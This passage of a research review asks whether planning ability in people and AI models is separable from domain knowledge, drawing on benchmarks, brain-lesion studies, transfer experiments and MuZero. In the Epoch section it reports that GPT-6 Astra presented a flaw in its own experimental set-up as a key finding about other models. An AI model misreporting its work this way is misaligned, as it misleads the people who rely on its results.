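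Developers have had the 25 public games since the launch and could generate thousands like them. ARC Prize tries to limit how much this helps by making the hidden games different and by keeping scores on the public games off its official leaderboard, though its *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* includes self-reported public scores for ARC-AGI-3. But comparing the hidden games with the public ones can't show how much the hidden games resemble OpenAI's or Google's private training data.

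At high effort, Astra scored 99.9% with its earlier reasoning preserved and 54.8% without it. This counts against the simplest version of that explanation, in which Astra had memorised solutions to the hidden games, because losing its reasoning should then have done little harm. Astra was apparently learning something important during each game. Practice on similar games could still have taught it how to learn them, for example by trying each key once, watching which objects move and treating a shrinking bar as a limit on moves.

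*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system in which people openly supplied some of these habits. It runs a smaller open model offline on one graphics card. The harness has the agent test hypotheses about the rules with short batches of moves, then record confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts in files. Frieder did not train the model on the test games, although one submission used a model with further reinforcement learning. The best submission scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard, which Frieder credits to many design and training choices rather than any one component. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won the competition with 72.56% and that the $700,000 grand prize went unclaimed.

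Whether such habits count against a general planner depends on how widely they apply. If planning is assembled from learned habits, a capable planner should have general routines for investigating new situations. Someone who thinks competence is mostly domain knowledge can reply that small grid games are themselves a domain, and that Astra became an expert in it. The two accounts could be tested in an unfamiliar world with a different format, where habits of experimenting and keeping track of rules should still help but knowledge of how grid games tend to work should not.

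### How robust the ability is

The games test only some of the ways a domain can be unfamiliar. ARC Prize acknowledges, in explaining why it does not call Astra a general AI, that the games' rules involve no chance and their goals are closed-ended. Nothing happens while the model thinks, and it can restart a level after a mistake. An agent learning to run a real delivery company would face late drivers, incomplete records and customers who change their minds, and some of its experiments would do permanent damage.

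GPT-6.2 Astra's scores in the two harnesses differ by 30 points, which is another reason for caution. Both harnesses present the same games with the same rules, so the model's apparent ability depends heavily on conditions unrelated to the domain. A model that plans well in one harness may fail in another that handles its memory badly.

Researchers could test robustness directly by changing one rule halfway through a game. To recover, a player would have to notice that its domain model was out of date, work out which part was wrong and make a new plan. The program Astra wrote to compare its predictions with the game would help with the first step. Researchers could compare how many actions models and people need to recover, and repeat the test with each harness.

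## Whether planning and knowledge vary independently across people and models

The models that win unfamiliar games also tend to know more chemistry and write better software than the models they beat. If planning is a separate ability, there should be exceptions to this pattern. Researchers can look for them by studying a few individuals closely for a dissociation, in which one ability is strong and the other is weak. They can also use factor analysis, which takes many individuals' scores on many tests and finds a few underlying scores that account for most of the results. Both methods rely on differences that already exist, so researchers don't have to train or damage anything, but it is often hard to tell what caused the differences.

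### People who pass the tests but can't run the errands

Shallice and Burgess's *Deficits in strategy application following frontal lobe damage in man* (1991) describes three people with injuries to the front of the brain. All three scored well on tests of perception, language and intelligence, and two also did well on various other tests of frontal lobe function. But all three had severe difficulty with two tests that required them to organise several fairly simple tasks over 15 to 30 minutes.

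One was the Multiple Errands Test, held on a shopping street. The patients had to buy a few items such as a loaf of bread, be at a certain spot 15 minutes after starting, and find out facts such as the price of tomatoes, while spending as little as possible. The other was a similar exercise at a desk. The patients typically spent too long on individual tasks.

Shallice and Burgess ruled out poor memory and lack of motivation. They argued that the patients could form an intention but couldn't bring it back to mind later unless something around them prompted it. For example, nothing in a shopping street reminds a person to be somewhere at a particular time.

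Standard tests can miss this problem because they rarely require people to organise their own behaviour for more than a few minutes or to manage competing tasks, as *Developing and Validating a Big-Store Multiple Errands Test* explains. Even a planning test can miss it. *Complex functions of human lateral frontopolar cortex* mentions a patient with damage to the very front of the brain who performed normally on the Tower of London, a puzzle in which people plan how to move coloured balls between pegs.

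The same article describes an architect with frontal damage, studied by Vinod Goel and Jordan Grafman. He scored average or above on a wide range of tests but could no longer produce designs, and had to retire. When Goel and Grafman gave him a design task, he still used his architectural knowledge skilfully to analyse the problem. But he did not start designing until about two-thirds of the way through the session, and then he produced three separate fragments that he never developed.

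This is close to a case of domain knowledge without the ability to plan with it, since both the knowledge and the failure were in his own profession. But it doesn't prove that he had lost a general planner. Open-ended work also requires switching approaches and judging when a plan is complete, and trouble with either could have stopped him.

### What a double dissociation would require

A one-way dissociation may also mean only that the failed task is harder. Suppose that a single mental resource supports everything a person does, and that a vocabulary test needs 30 units of it while a set of errands needs 80. An injury that cut someone's supply from 100 units to 50 would leave them able to pass the vocabulary test but not to do the errands, even though it affected only one general ability.

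A double dissociation rules out this explanation. It requires a second person with the opposite pattern, who fails the vocabulary test but manages the errands. For planning, this would be someone who has lost their knowledge of a domain but plans well in it once somebody explains the rules.

Semantic dementia offers partial evidence that planning ability can survive the loss of knowledge. The disease gradually destroys knowledge of what words and objects mean, yet in its early stages many patients still do well on abstract visual puzzles. But solving these puzzles isn't the same as planning, and a full test would have to use a domain that the patient once knew.

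Studies of larger groups have compared problem-solving with language. The multiple-demand network is a set of regions in the frontal and parietal lobes that become more active during many kinds of difficult task. In 2010 Alexandra Woolgar, John Duncan and colleagues studied 80 people with localized brain damage. The amount of damage inside this network predicted loss of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve new problems, much better than the amount of damage elsewhere. In 2018 Woolgar, Duncan and others reported that damage to the network predicted a loss of fluid intelligence but not difficulty producing words, while damage to the brain's language regions predicted difficulty producing words but not a loss of fluid intelligence.

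This is good evidence that people have some machinery for solving new problems that is not part of their language system. But Shallice and Burgess's patients did well on intelligence tests and still struggled to organise a set of errands, so that task requires something else. María Roca, Duncan and colleagues found in 2010 that lower fluid intelligence explained why patients with frontal damage did badly on some classic tests, but not why they struggled to divide their time among several jobs. Planning in people may therefore involve at least two abilities, working out a solution and keeping track of intentions while acting. Language models may have a similar split, since some were much better at writing complete plans than at acting one step at a time.

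Even a double dissociation wouldn't prove that two abilities have separate mechanisms. In 1995 the psychologist David Plaut damaged a neural network that had learned to read words. Some kinds of damage mostly affected words for concrete things and others mostly affected abstract words, although no part of the network was dedicated to either kind of word.

### A general factor in people and models

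People without brain damage rarely show such sharp contrasts. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Researchers can summarise this pattern with a general factor, the single score for each person that best predicts their results across tests. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that such a factor typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation in people's test scores, which leaves room for abilities to vary independently. For example, average fluid intelligence declines from early adulthood, while vocabulary keeps growing for decades.

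If every pair of tests has the same correlation *r*, the share of the variation that a general factor accounts for depends only on *r* and the number of tests, *K*:

$$\text{share} = \frac{1 + (K - 1)\,r}{K}$$

With five tests and a correlation of 0.5, the share is 3/5, or 60%. If the tests were unrelated, it would be 20%, the same as a single test contributes. This formula is for principal component analysis, which several of the studies of AI models used and which is closely related to factor analysis.

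These studies treat each model as a test-taker and each benchmark as a test. Their early results disagreed. Burnell and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 language models on 27 tasks and found three factors, which they called reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. Ilić and Gignac (2024) analysed 591 models on 12 benchmarks and found one dominant factor that accounted for about 66% of the variation. They thought this factor resembled accumulated knowledge more than fluid intelligence, and suggested calling it achievement.

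Krakauer found an even stronger factor, which accounted for 90% of the variation among 19 models scored on all five benchmarks in a set covering general knowledge, mathematics, science and programming. The research group Epoch AI also found that models that rank high on one benchmark tend to rank high on others. Across 17 benchmarks, the median correlation between rankings was 0.73, and it was almost as high for benchmarks in different categories (0.68) as for those in the same category (0.79).

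Much of this agreement could come from progress over time. Epoch AI points out that models released years apart differ on almost any task. A sample of people aged five to twenty would also show a strong general factor, spanning arithmetic and throwing a ball. When Krakauer removed the average improvement over time from each benchmark, the general factor's share fell from 90% to 77%. That correction doesn't account for model size. A small model usually does worse than a large one from the same month at nearly everything, which would produce a general factor even if training had taught both models thousands of unconnected skills.

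Krakauer thinks the factor has weakened as developers have specialised. On four of the benchmarks, it accounted for 92% of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among four models released from September 2024, when reasoning models appeared. Krakauer acknowledges that four models are far too few to establish a change.

After removing the general factor from the set of five benchmarks, Krakauer found mostly negative correlations among the remaining scores, averaging −0.24, and took this as a sign of specialisation. But the method produces much of this effect. If five benchmarks contribute about equally to the general score, the remaining scores must roughly cancel out across them, which makes the average correlation about −0.25 even without real specialisation. The more informative result is that contest mathematics still correlated with difficult science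 questions, and simpler arithmetic with short programming exercises. That looks like a division between hard and routine problems, which isn't the same as a division between planning and knowledge.

### How many small abilities can look like one

In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that a general factor can appear even when there is no general ability. Suppose there are 900 small, unrelated abilities, and each test uses a random 600 of them. Any two tests will share about 400, so the correlation between them will be about 400/600, or 0.67. With 12 tests, a general factor would account for 69% of the variation, slightly more than Ilić and Gignac found. The factor appears because some people have more of the small abilities that most of the tests use.

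A general-purpose planner could produce the same correlations, because every test that required planning would depend on it. The general factor in AI models is therefore compatible with Wentworth's retargetable search, a large collection of learned habits, and Hanson's view that capable systems consist of a great many pieces of content.

Most benchmarks make the problem worse because they mix planning with knowledge. A model that fails a programming test may have lacked knowledge of the software library, or it may have organised the work badly. Researchers could instead give many models of similar size and age two tests in each of several domains, one on facts about the domain and one that supplies all the rules and requires a plan. If planning is a separate ability, models' planning scores in logistics should correlate more strongly with their planning scores in hospital scheduling than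 with their factual scores in logistics.

Thomson's small abilities could still produce this result if all the planning tests used many of the same ones. The dispute would then be less about whether planning is separate from domain knowledge than about whether planning is one process or many.

### What agent tasks add

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* analyzed scores on benchmarks created since 2023, including long tasks for agents as well as exam-style questions. It covered models with at least eight scores, and Epoch filled the many gaps in the data with estimates based on similar entries. A general component accounted for about half the variation. A second component was borderline statistically significant. Relative to their general level, models that scored high on it were good at simulated office work, operating a computer and the factory-building game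 Factorio, while those that scored low were better at understanding video, visual physics puzzles and the hardest mathematics problems.

The five models with the highest scores on this component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI, hence the name "Claudiness". The component is hard to interpret as planning ability, because long agent tasks and very hard mathematics both require a lot of planning but are at opposite ends of it. Agent tasks also share practical skills, such as using tools and navigating software. Epoch suggests a simpler explanation, that Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents and the resulting skills didn't carry over to advanced mathematics.

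Epoch contrasts two explanations for the general component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, and models get better at everything because customers want everything and developers can afford to provide it. Epoch regards Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, and developers' heavy spending on specialised training data as stronger evidence. It suggests testing models on something unusual that they haven't trained on. ARC-AGI-3 was probably close to such a test when it launched, and models that led other benchmarks scored below 1% on it.

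AI models still showed specialisation in the autumn of 2026. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports scores on Epoch's capabilities index, where GPT-5 scores 150. GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 overall, by 166 to 164, and set a record of 170 in mathematics, but Fable 5.1 led in software engineering, by 167 to 164. This is a small double dissociation between two domains, rather than between planning and knowledge.

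### The length of tasks in different domains

METR, which evaluates AI models, measures the length of task that a model completes 50% of the time, based on how long the task takes a human. It calls this length the model's time horizon. If a single planning ability limited the time horizon, it should be similar in all the domains the model knows well.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compared nine benchmarks. The basic model assumes that the chance of success falls smoothly as tasks get longer:

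$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}$$

Here *h* is the time horizon, *t* is how long the task takes a person, and β sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. METR used β = 0.6 where it couldn't estimate β from the data. With that value, a model with a 100-minute horizon would complete about 77% of 25-minute tasks and 23% of 400-minute tasks.

In software, contest mathematics and science questions, the best models of the time had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more, which doubled every two to six months. Their horizons for operating a computer through its screen or a web page were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at similar rates. Tesla's self-driving system improved much more slowly, with its horizon doubling about every 20 months.

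The gap of 40 to 100 times in time horizons may have little to do with planning, though it seems to count against a single planning ability. Inaccurate mouse clicks occurred in 75% of the failures examined on one computer-use benchmark, and a person who planned perfectly but kept missing the buttons would also have a short horizon. METR doubts that misclicks explain the poor results on a second benchmark, where models could read the web page as text. It also warns that all these estimates are noisy and that many fall outside the range of task lengths tested.

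The similar growth rates have two possible explanations. A general ability might have raised performance in every domain, from a lower starting point in domains where models lacked other skills. Or developers might have improved models in each domain separately, at about the same speed.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which tracks performance on software tasks, provides more direct evidence. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If length alone decided the outcome, most of these tasks would have given mixed results. Something particular to each task must also have mattered, but it could have been missing knowledge or a structure that made planning harder.

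By May 2026, the software tasks had become too easy to measure the best models. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that any time horizon estimate above 16 hours was unreliable. METR still expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable work.

### Offices and robots

Epoch AI has also tried models on its own work, grading them by the standards it uses for employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the requirements on average. They did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended ones that required judgement. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of runs produced nothing. It then presented these failures as a key finding about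 the models instead of a mistake in its own set-up.

A month later, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch's general index, reached the employee standard on any task. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempts. Some of the models Everitt and colleagues tested in 2025 had also settled too early.

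Like Shallice and Burgess's patients, these models score well on tests with clear instructions and struggle when they have to organise the work themselves, but the causes may be very different. Epoch's tasks also depend on taste and a sense of what matters in a particular organisation, so a low score could reflect missing knowledge as easily as weak planning.

Robot tasks can be the opposite, easy to plan but hard to execute. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test in which language models controlled a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, two three-fingered hands and a camera. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice attempts and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and task details.

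GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Every model walked the robot to its destination every time, and Astra succeeded in every attempt at playing melodies on a toy piano and adding numbers on an abacus. But across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and no laundry ended up in the washing machine.

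The plan for loading a dish is to pick it up, carry it to the rack and let go. Models that can plan hundreds of moves in Blocksworld can presumably work this out easily. They seem to lack competence at grasping and placing objects, and their general planning ability didn't make up for it in five practice attempts.

Earlier robot tests by Anthropic support this interpretation. Models mostly failed when they had to control a robot's joints directly, but they completed real navigation and handling tasks when they could supervise a controller that had already learned to move. The controller supplied the physical skill, so the language model only had to decide how to use it.

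## Whether training or removing one changes the other

To find out why planning and knowledge tend to rise together, experimenters can train two copies of one model identically except in one respect. For example, only one copy might practise planning deliveries. This rules out the differences in size and age that complicate comparisons between existing models. If the copy that practised then plans better in a hospital than the other copy, the practice is almost certainly the reason.

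Training meant to teach planning may also teach a model to write in the format a test requires, which could raise its score without improving its plans.

### Training a small model to plan

In *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B, a language model with 1.7 billion parameters, to produce a valid plan when given a PDDL domain and problem. They generated 40,000 training tasks in ten domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition and used a classical planner to solve them. They then tested the model on 1,000 new tasks from the same ten domains and 500 from two domains not used in training, Rover and Briefcase.

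After three passes through the examples, the model solved 82.9% of the new tasks in the ten familiar domains and none of the 500 in the two unfamiliar ones. In the unfamiliar domains, it could follow the new rules, writing correct PDDL and seldom choosing an impossible action, but it went in circles or wandered without getting closer to the goal.

The researchers also tried three variations:

| Training | Average, ten familiar domains | Blocksworld | Maintenance | Parking | Satellite | Two unfamiliar domains |
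|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original names and format | 82.9% | 90% | 98% | 56% | 16% | 0% |
| Arbitrary names | 71.4% | 100% | 0% | 45% | 13% | 0% |
| Shorter plan format | 72.2% | 4% | 99% | 62% | 16% | 0% |
| Shorter format, with rewards from a plan checker | 78.1% | 92% | 98% | 14% | 34% | 0% |

For the arbitrary names, they chose new symbols for every task, so the model couldn't learn a symbol's meaning in one task and reuse it in another. They take the 11.5-point drop as evidence that the model relied on the names. But most of the drop comes from Maintenance, where the success rate fell from 98% to zero. In the other nine domains, the average success rate fell only from 81% to 79%.

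In most domains, the model planned about as well without meaningful names, but it still couldn't plan in a new domain. It had apparently learned the structure of particular domains, which renaming doesn't change. This makes it harder to use obfuscated tasks as a test of general planning.

In the last variation, the model wrote its own plans and a checking program scored them. A valid plan earned 1 point, a plan that broke no rules but missed the goal earned 0.1, and an impossible action lost 0.1. Any valid plan earned full marks, so training no longer favored the classical planner's choices. The model improved from 51.9% to 80.1% in half a pass through the data, but still solved nothing in the unfamiliar domains.

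The individual figures are not very stable. With the original names, the Blocksworld score was 96% after one pass, 50% after two and 90% after three, and the researchers ran each version only once. The zeros in the last column are much more reliable, although they cover only two domains.

Language models may still be able to learn to plan in general. Qwen3-1.7B is tiny by current standards, and it learned to write plans without reasoning first. It solved only 16% of Satellite tasks even after training on thousands of Satellite examples, so it may have been too small for some domains. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a far larger reasoning model, solved a third of the disguised Rovers tasks that Corrêa and colleagues gave it. Ten domains may also be too few for training to favour search over stored responses, because a network may be able to store separate responses for each domain.

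The experiment shows that a model can plan well in ten domains without being a general planner. A useful follow-up would keep the number of examples at 40,000 but draw them from 10, 100 or 1,000 domains. If general planning emerges from varied training, success in unfamiliar domains should rise with the number of training domains.

### From mathematics to other tasks

Many more researchers have trained models on one kind of reasoning and tested them on others. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) first compared more than 20 existing models that were good at mathematics. Models trained with reinforcement learning tended to do better on other tasks than those trained to imitate written solutions, but the models also differed in size, design and training data.

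Huan and colleagues therefore ran a controlled experiment with copies of one model, Qwen3-14B-Base, and about 47,000 mathematics problems. One copy used reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct final answer. Two others imitated solutions from a larger model, which wrote out long reasoning for one copy and answered without it for the other. These were the scores, in per cent:

| Test | Before training | Imitation, long reasoning | Imitation, no long reasoning | Reinforcement learning |
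|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (average of four tests) | 27.7 | 49.8 | 32.3 | 53.8 |
| Questions about planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 69.3 | 65.4 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 23.5 | 40.6 |
| Difficult science questions (GPQA) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 48.7 | 57.7 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 41.4 | 70.0 |

The original model's score of 10.7% on ACPBench is well below what random guessing would achieve, because the benchmark consists of true-or-false and multiple-choice questions, such as whether an action is possible in a given state. The model must often have failed to give a usable answer, so its large gain after practising mathematics may not reflect better planning. The copy that imitated short solutions supports this explanation, because it hardly improved at mathematics but got the highest score on the planning questions.

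The same problem affects the measure of transfer that Huan and colleagues use:

$$\text{transferability index} = \frac{\text{average relative gain on other tests}}{\text{average relative gain in mathematics}} \times 100$$

On the other reasoning tests, the reinforcement-learning copy has an index of about 80, which falls to about 15 without ACPBench. The short-solution copy has an index of 742, because the index divides its very large gain on ACPBench by its very small gain in mathematics.

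The programming result is better evidence of transfer. Reinforcement learning on mathematics raised the programming score by 11 points, while imitation lowered it. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) reports a similar contrast in models trained to find counterexamples to mathematical statements. On a separate test of school mathematics, reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 83% to 88%, while imitation alone left it at 82%. The original model already formatted its answers correctly on that test, so better formatting doesn't explain the gain. But this transfer is between two closely related kinds of mathematics.

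Huan and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning changed the model much less than imitation did. Asked for a resignation email, the copy trained to imitate long reasoning filled its response with words suited to solving an equation, such as "wait" and "alternatively". The copy trained with reinforcement learning used nearly the same words as the original model would have. This small change suggests that reinforcement learning may mostly help a model use abilities it already has.

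### Where transfer stops

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, tested this idea in six domains: mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles, questions about tables, and "simulation" (predicting what a program will do without running it). They trained copies of a 7-billion-parameter model on 3,000 examples from one domain at a time, and another copy on all six. They got similar results with a 32-billion-parameter model.

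The model improved at mathematics, programming and science whichever domain it practised, but it improved much at logic, simulation and tables only when it practised them directly. Cheng and colleagues think the model had seen so much mathematics, programming and science in its earlier training that practice on almost anything brought out abilities it already had. They think the other three domains required it to learn something new. Practice in other domains helped little on the hardest tests, even in mathematics.

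The researchers also gave the models repeated attempts at the same problems. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the original 7B model caught up with the version trained by reinforcement learning when each had 64 attempts, so it could already solve those problems, but not reliably. On zebra puzzles, in which the solver works out from clues who lives in which house, the trained version could solve problems that the original couldn't solve even in many attempts.

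A zebra puzzle supplies all the facts needed to solve it, so a lack of knowledge is unlikely to explain a low score. If practice at mathematics built a general ability to work through problems, it should help with these puzzles. But three 7B models that other researchers had trained mainly on mathematics or science scored 1% or less, while the model trained on all six domains scored 39.4%. Part of this gap may again come from formatting, because the test gives partial credit and a model that guessed in the right format should score more than 1%.

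*When Domains Interact* (2026) reports that a model scored about 97% on a logic test after training on logic, but only about 30% after training on mathematics or science. Training in other domains barely improved its score on a puzzle test. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), reinforcement learning on ordinary chat requests improved mathematics and programming nearly as much as training on mathematics did. If chat requests work nearly as well, then a gain in programming after mathematics training is weak evidence that the model has transferred a method of reasoning.

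Transfer also depends on which domain the model is trained on. *Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) used estimates of transfer from each domain to choose what to train two small models on next, and gained 1.6 to 2.8 percentage points over other selection methods. This resembles Singley and Anderson's text-editor experiments, in which skill transferred to the extent that two tasks shared rules. A single general skill could also produce uneven transfer if some domains exercise it much more than others.

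All of these experiments used models with 32 billion parameters or fewer, and none tested whether training in one planning domain helps a model produce valid plans in another. They are evidence that gains from reinforcement learning can spread to other tasks without a general planner, but they don't rule one out in larger models with more varied training.

### Taking hacking out of the training data

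In 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model with nearly 3 trillion parameters, to limit misuse. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a version trained with that material solved 90.5% of the tasks on Moonshot's own hacking test. The released version solved 81%, and its predecessor, Kimi K3, solved 33.3%.

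Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model got steadily better at breaking into software as Moonshot increased its training. Moonshot traced this to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning. It removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks. The hacking test uses recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model receives the program, its source code and a short hint, and has three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing.

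The released version therefore kept 83% of the improvement over K3, although Moonshot had removed the material that most obviously taught hacking. That percentage somewhat understates the effect of the removal, because scores near the top of a test can't rise much further. The share of tasks the model failed doubled, from 9.5% to 19%.

One explanation is that the model has a general ability to investigate a problem, form a plan and carry it out, and can apply it to hacking with little specialised training. According to Kimi's announcement, K3.1 Pro underwent reinforcement learning across hundreds of domains, the kind of training Wentworth expects to produce general components.

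But general improvement can't easily explain the size of the gain. On Moonshot's test of long programming tasks, which also require planning over many steps, K3.1 Pro scored 61.2% to K3's 55.95%, a gain of about 5 points, compared with 48 on the hacking test. The two tests may differ in how much a given improvement raises the score, but better general planning should have helped on both.

K3's results also show that broad competence isn't enough for hacking. In July, British and American government testers found that it lagged well behind the leading US models. K3 scored 32.2% overall, compared with an average of 76.2% for the top US models (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, while the best US models completed 28.5, according to NIST, the US standards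 agency.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* contrasts these results with K3's strong scores on general tests. It suggests that Moonshot may have trained K3 largely on answers from Anthropic's Claude, as a US official has alleged. Claude's safety filters block advanced hacking requests, so those answers would contain little about hacking. If this is right, K3 was strong in general but weak at hacking because it lacked domain knowledge.

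A second explanation for the 81% is that some security material remained in the model's training. Moonshot built K3.1 Pro on top of K3, so the new model inherited what K3 had learned. K3 could already solve a third of the tasks, and further practice in other domains may have helped the new model use this knowledge more reliably, as it did with mathematics in Cheng and colleagues' experiments. Filters also miss relevant text, such as a programmer's report about a memory error, which may contain much of what an attacker needs without mentioning security.

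A third possibility is that the model rebuilt the missing knowledge from ordinary programming. To fix a crash, a programmer may have to work out how a bad input overwrites the program's memory. An attacker uses much the same reasoning to choose an input that overwrites it in a way that helps the attack. The test makes this reasoning easier by supplying the source code and a hint. If so, hacking and programming are not separate domains, and removing the material labelled "security" removed only part of the relevant knowledge.

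All three explanations could be partly right, and the published scores can't separate them. Moonshot removed both texts about hacking and practice at hacking, so the cuts affected the model's knowledge and its skill in using it. Researchers with access to both versions could test them on factual questions about attack techniques, then on tasks with the necessary techniques fully explained. If the released version knew much less but did as well as the other version once it had the explanations, its ability to plan an attack would have survived a loss of domain knowledge.

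### A learned model with a separate search

Researchers can intervene more precisely when they have built planning and domain knowledge as separate parts. DeepMind's MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero, is the best-known example that also learns its domain. AlphaZero needed a program containing the rules of the game in order to look ahead. MuZero, which DeepMind described in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), learns a model to take the program's place. It has three learned functions:

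$$s_0 = h(o), \qquad (r, s') = g(s, a), \qquad (p, v) = f(s)$$

The function *h* turns an observation, such as the image on the screen, into an internal state. Given a state and an action, *g* predicts the next state and the immediate reward. For any state, *f* identifies promising actions and estimates the total future reward.

A search procedure written by programmers chooses each move by trying out sequences of actions inside this model. It concentrates on actions that *f* recommends and on those that have led to good predictions so far. Training then adjusts *f* to recommend what the search chose. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the search improves the training, which in turn improves later searches. Soar's stored rules are similar in that each records the result of an earlier search.

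MuZero's search is separate from its domain model by design, and the same method works for Go and for Atari video games. But MuZero is not easy to retarget, because its model only has to predict what matters for planning towards the reward it trained on. Although the search could accept a new goal, the learned functions might not support it without more training.

Hamrick and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, modified or removed parts of MuZero's search to find out what each contributed. In most of the environments they tried, the search helped mainly during training, by providing better actions to learn from and more informative experience. Simple, shallow searches often did as well as more complex ones. The search therefore seems to be valuable mainly because it trains a policy network that can then achieve much of the same performance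 without searching.

When MuZero was tested in unfamiliar situations, where planning should have the greatest advantage over habit, searching helped only slightly, and only when the learned model was highly accurate. Errors in a model build up as a planner looks further ahead. If each predicted step has an independent 95% chance of being right, a ten-step prediction is entirely right only 60% of the time. Even a completely general planner can be of little use in a new setting if its domain model doesn't cover that setting.

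Hamrick and colleagues point out that many popular test environments may not require sophisticated planning. Search matters far more in Go. In 2017 DeepMind rated its program AlphaGo Zero at 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it, a large enough gap that the version with search would win practically every game. How much a given separate planner adds therefore depends on the domain.

### Language models that write for planners

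A language model can also supply the domain knowledge and leave the search to a classical planner. This could solve the problem McCarthy identified, which is that somebody has to write the rules. *Automating Domain Model Generation and Refinements for LLM-Symbolic Planning* (2026) describes a system that drafts a PDDL domain from a plain-language description and then refines the draft.

When a language model writes a PDDL description for a separate planner to solve, the planner is reliable but the description often isn't. In *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026), a baseline language model's descriptions led to a successful plan only about 13% of the time for problems with 10 objects, and about 9% for those with 40. Feedback from the planner helped in many domains, but in one that involves managing limited resources, the model learned to write more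 valid PDDL without a matching gain in plans that worked. Improving the description can thus raise planning success a great deal without changing the planner, as one would expect if planning ability and domain competence are separable.

Language models can also write the guidance a planner uses. In 2025 Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp had language models write a set of heuristics for each domain as short Python programs, then used the best in each set to guide an ordinary search. The search solved more new tasks with these heuristics than with standard general-purpose ones such as FF's relaxed-plan estimate. TLPlan's developers had to write such guidance by hand for the 2002 competition.

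In *GenePlan*, Murray, Dervovic and colleagues (2026) had a language model write a complete planning program for each domain. The system generated many candidate programs, kept those that produced the shortest plans and asked the model to improve on them. On a plan-quality scale where 1 is best, the programs averaged 0.91 across eight domains, two of them new, compared with 0.93 for leading classical planners and 0.64 for the language model when it reasoned through each problem and wrote the plan itself. The programs cost an average of $1.82 per domain to create with GPT-4o, an older model, and then solved each new task in about half a second.

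Each of these programs works in only one domain, so one written for deliveries would be useless in a hospital. The process that produced them is general, but it needs a language model that can propose strategies from a description of the rules and a reliable way to test those strategies. GPT-4o was evidently better at describing how to solve a class of problems than at carrying out the solution to any one of them.

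## Whether networks contain a planning mechanism that can be given another goal

A user can give a classical planner a new goal by editing one line of its problem file. Wentworth's proposal to retarget a network's search assumes that a trained network contains a search process whose goal can also be changed. Test scores can't establish this, because a network could reach many goals by storing separate habits for each. Researchers therefore look for the mechanism by reading and changing the network's internal activity.

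### Reading activity and changing it

Each layer of a running network produces numbers called activations. Researchers might record a delivery network's activations while the truck is in Lyon, then train a probe to predict from them the city the truck will visit two moves later. If the probe is usually right on new examples, the activations contain information about the route ahead.

That information needn't be a plan. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that only ever writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict its output far in advance, although counting in twos takes no planning. The answer may also be in the prompt. *Before the Choice* (2026) set out to test whether a model represents where an unchosen path would have ended. In all 300 pilot problems, the answer matched the smallest reward printed in the prompt, so the study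 replaced the test before looking at any activations.

A probe can also miss information that the model has. On seven-by-seven grids, Arghal and colleagues looked at moves that seemed wrong on the map their probe had recovered from the model. On the real map, 86.6% of these moves were right.

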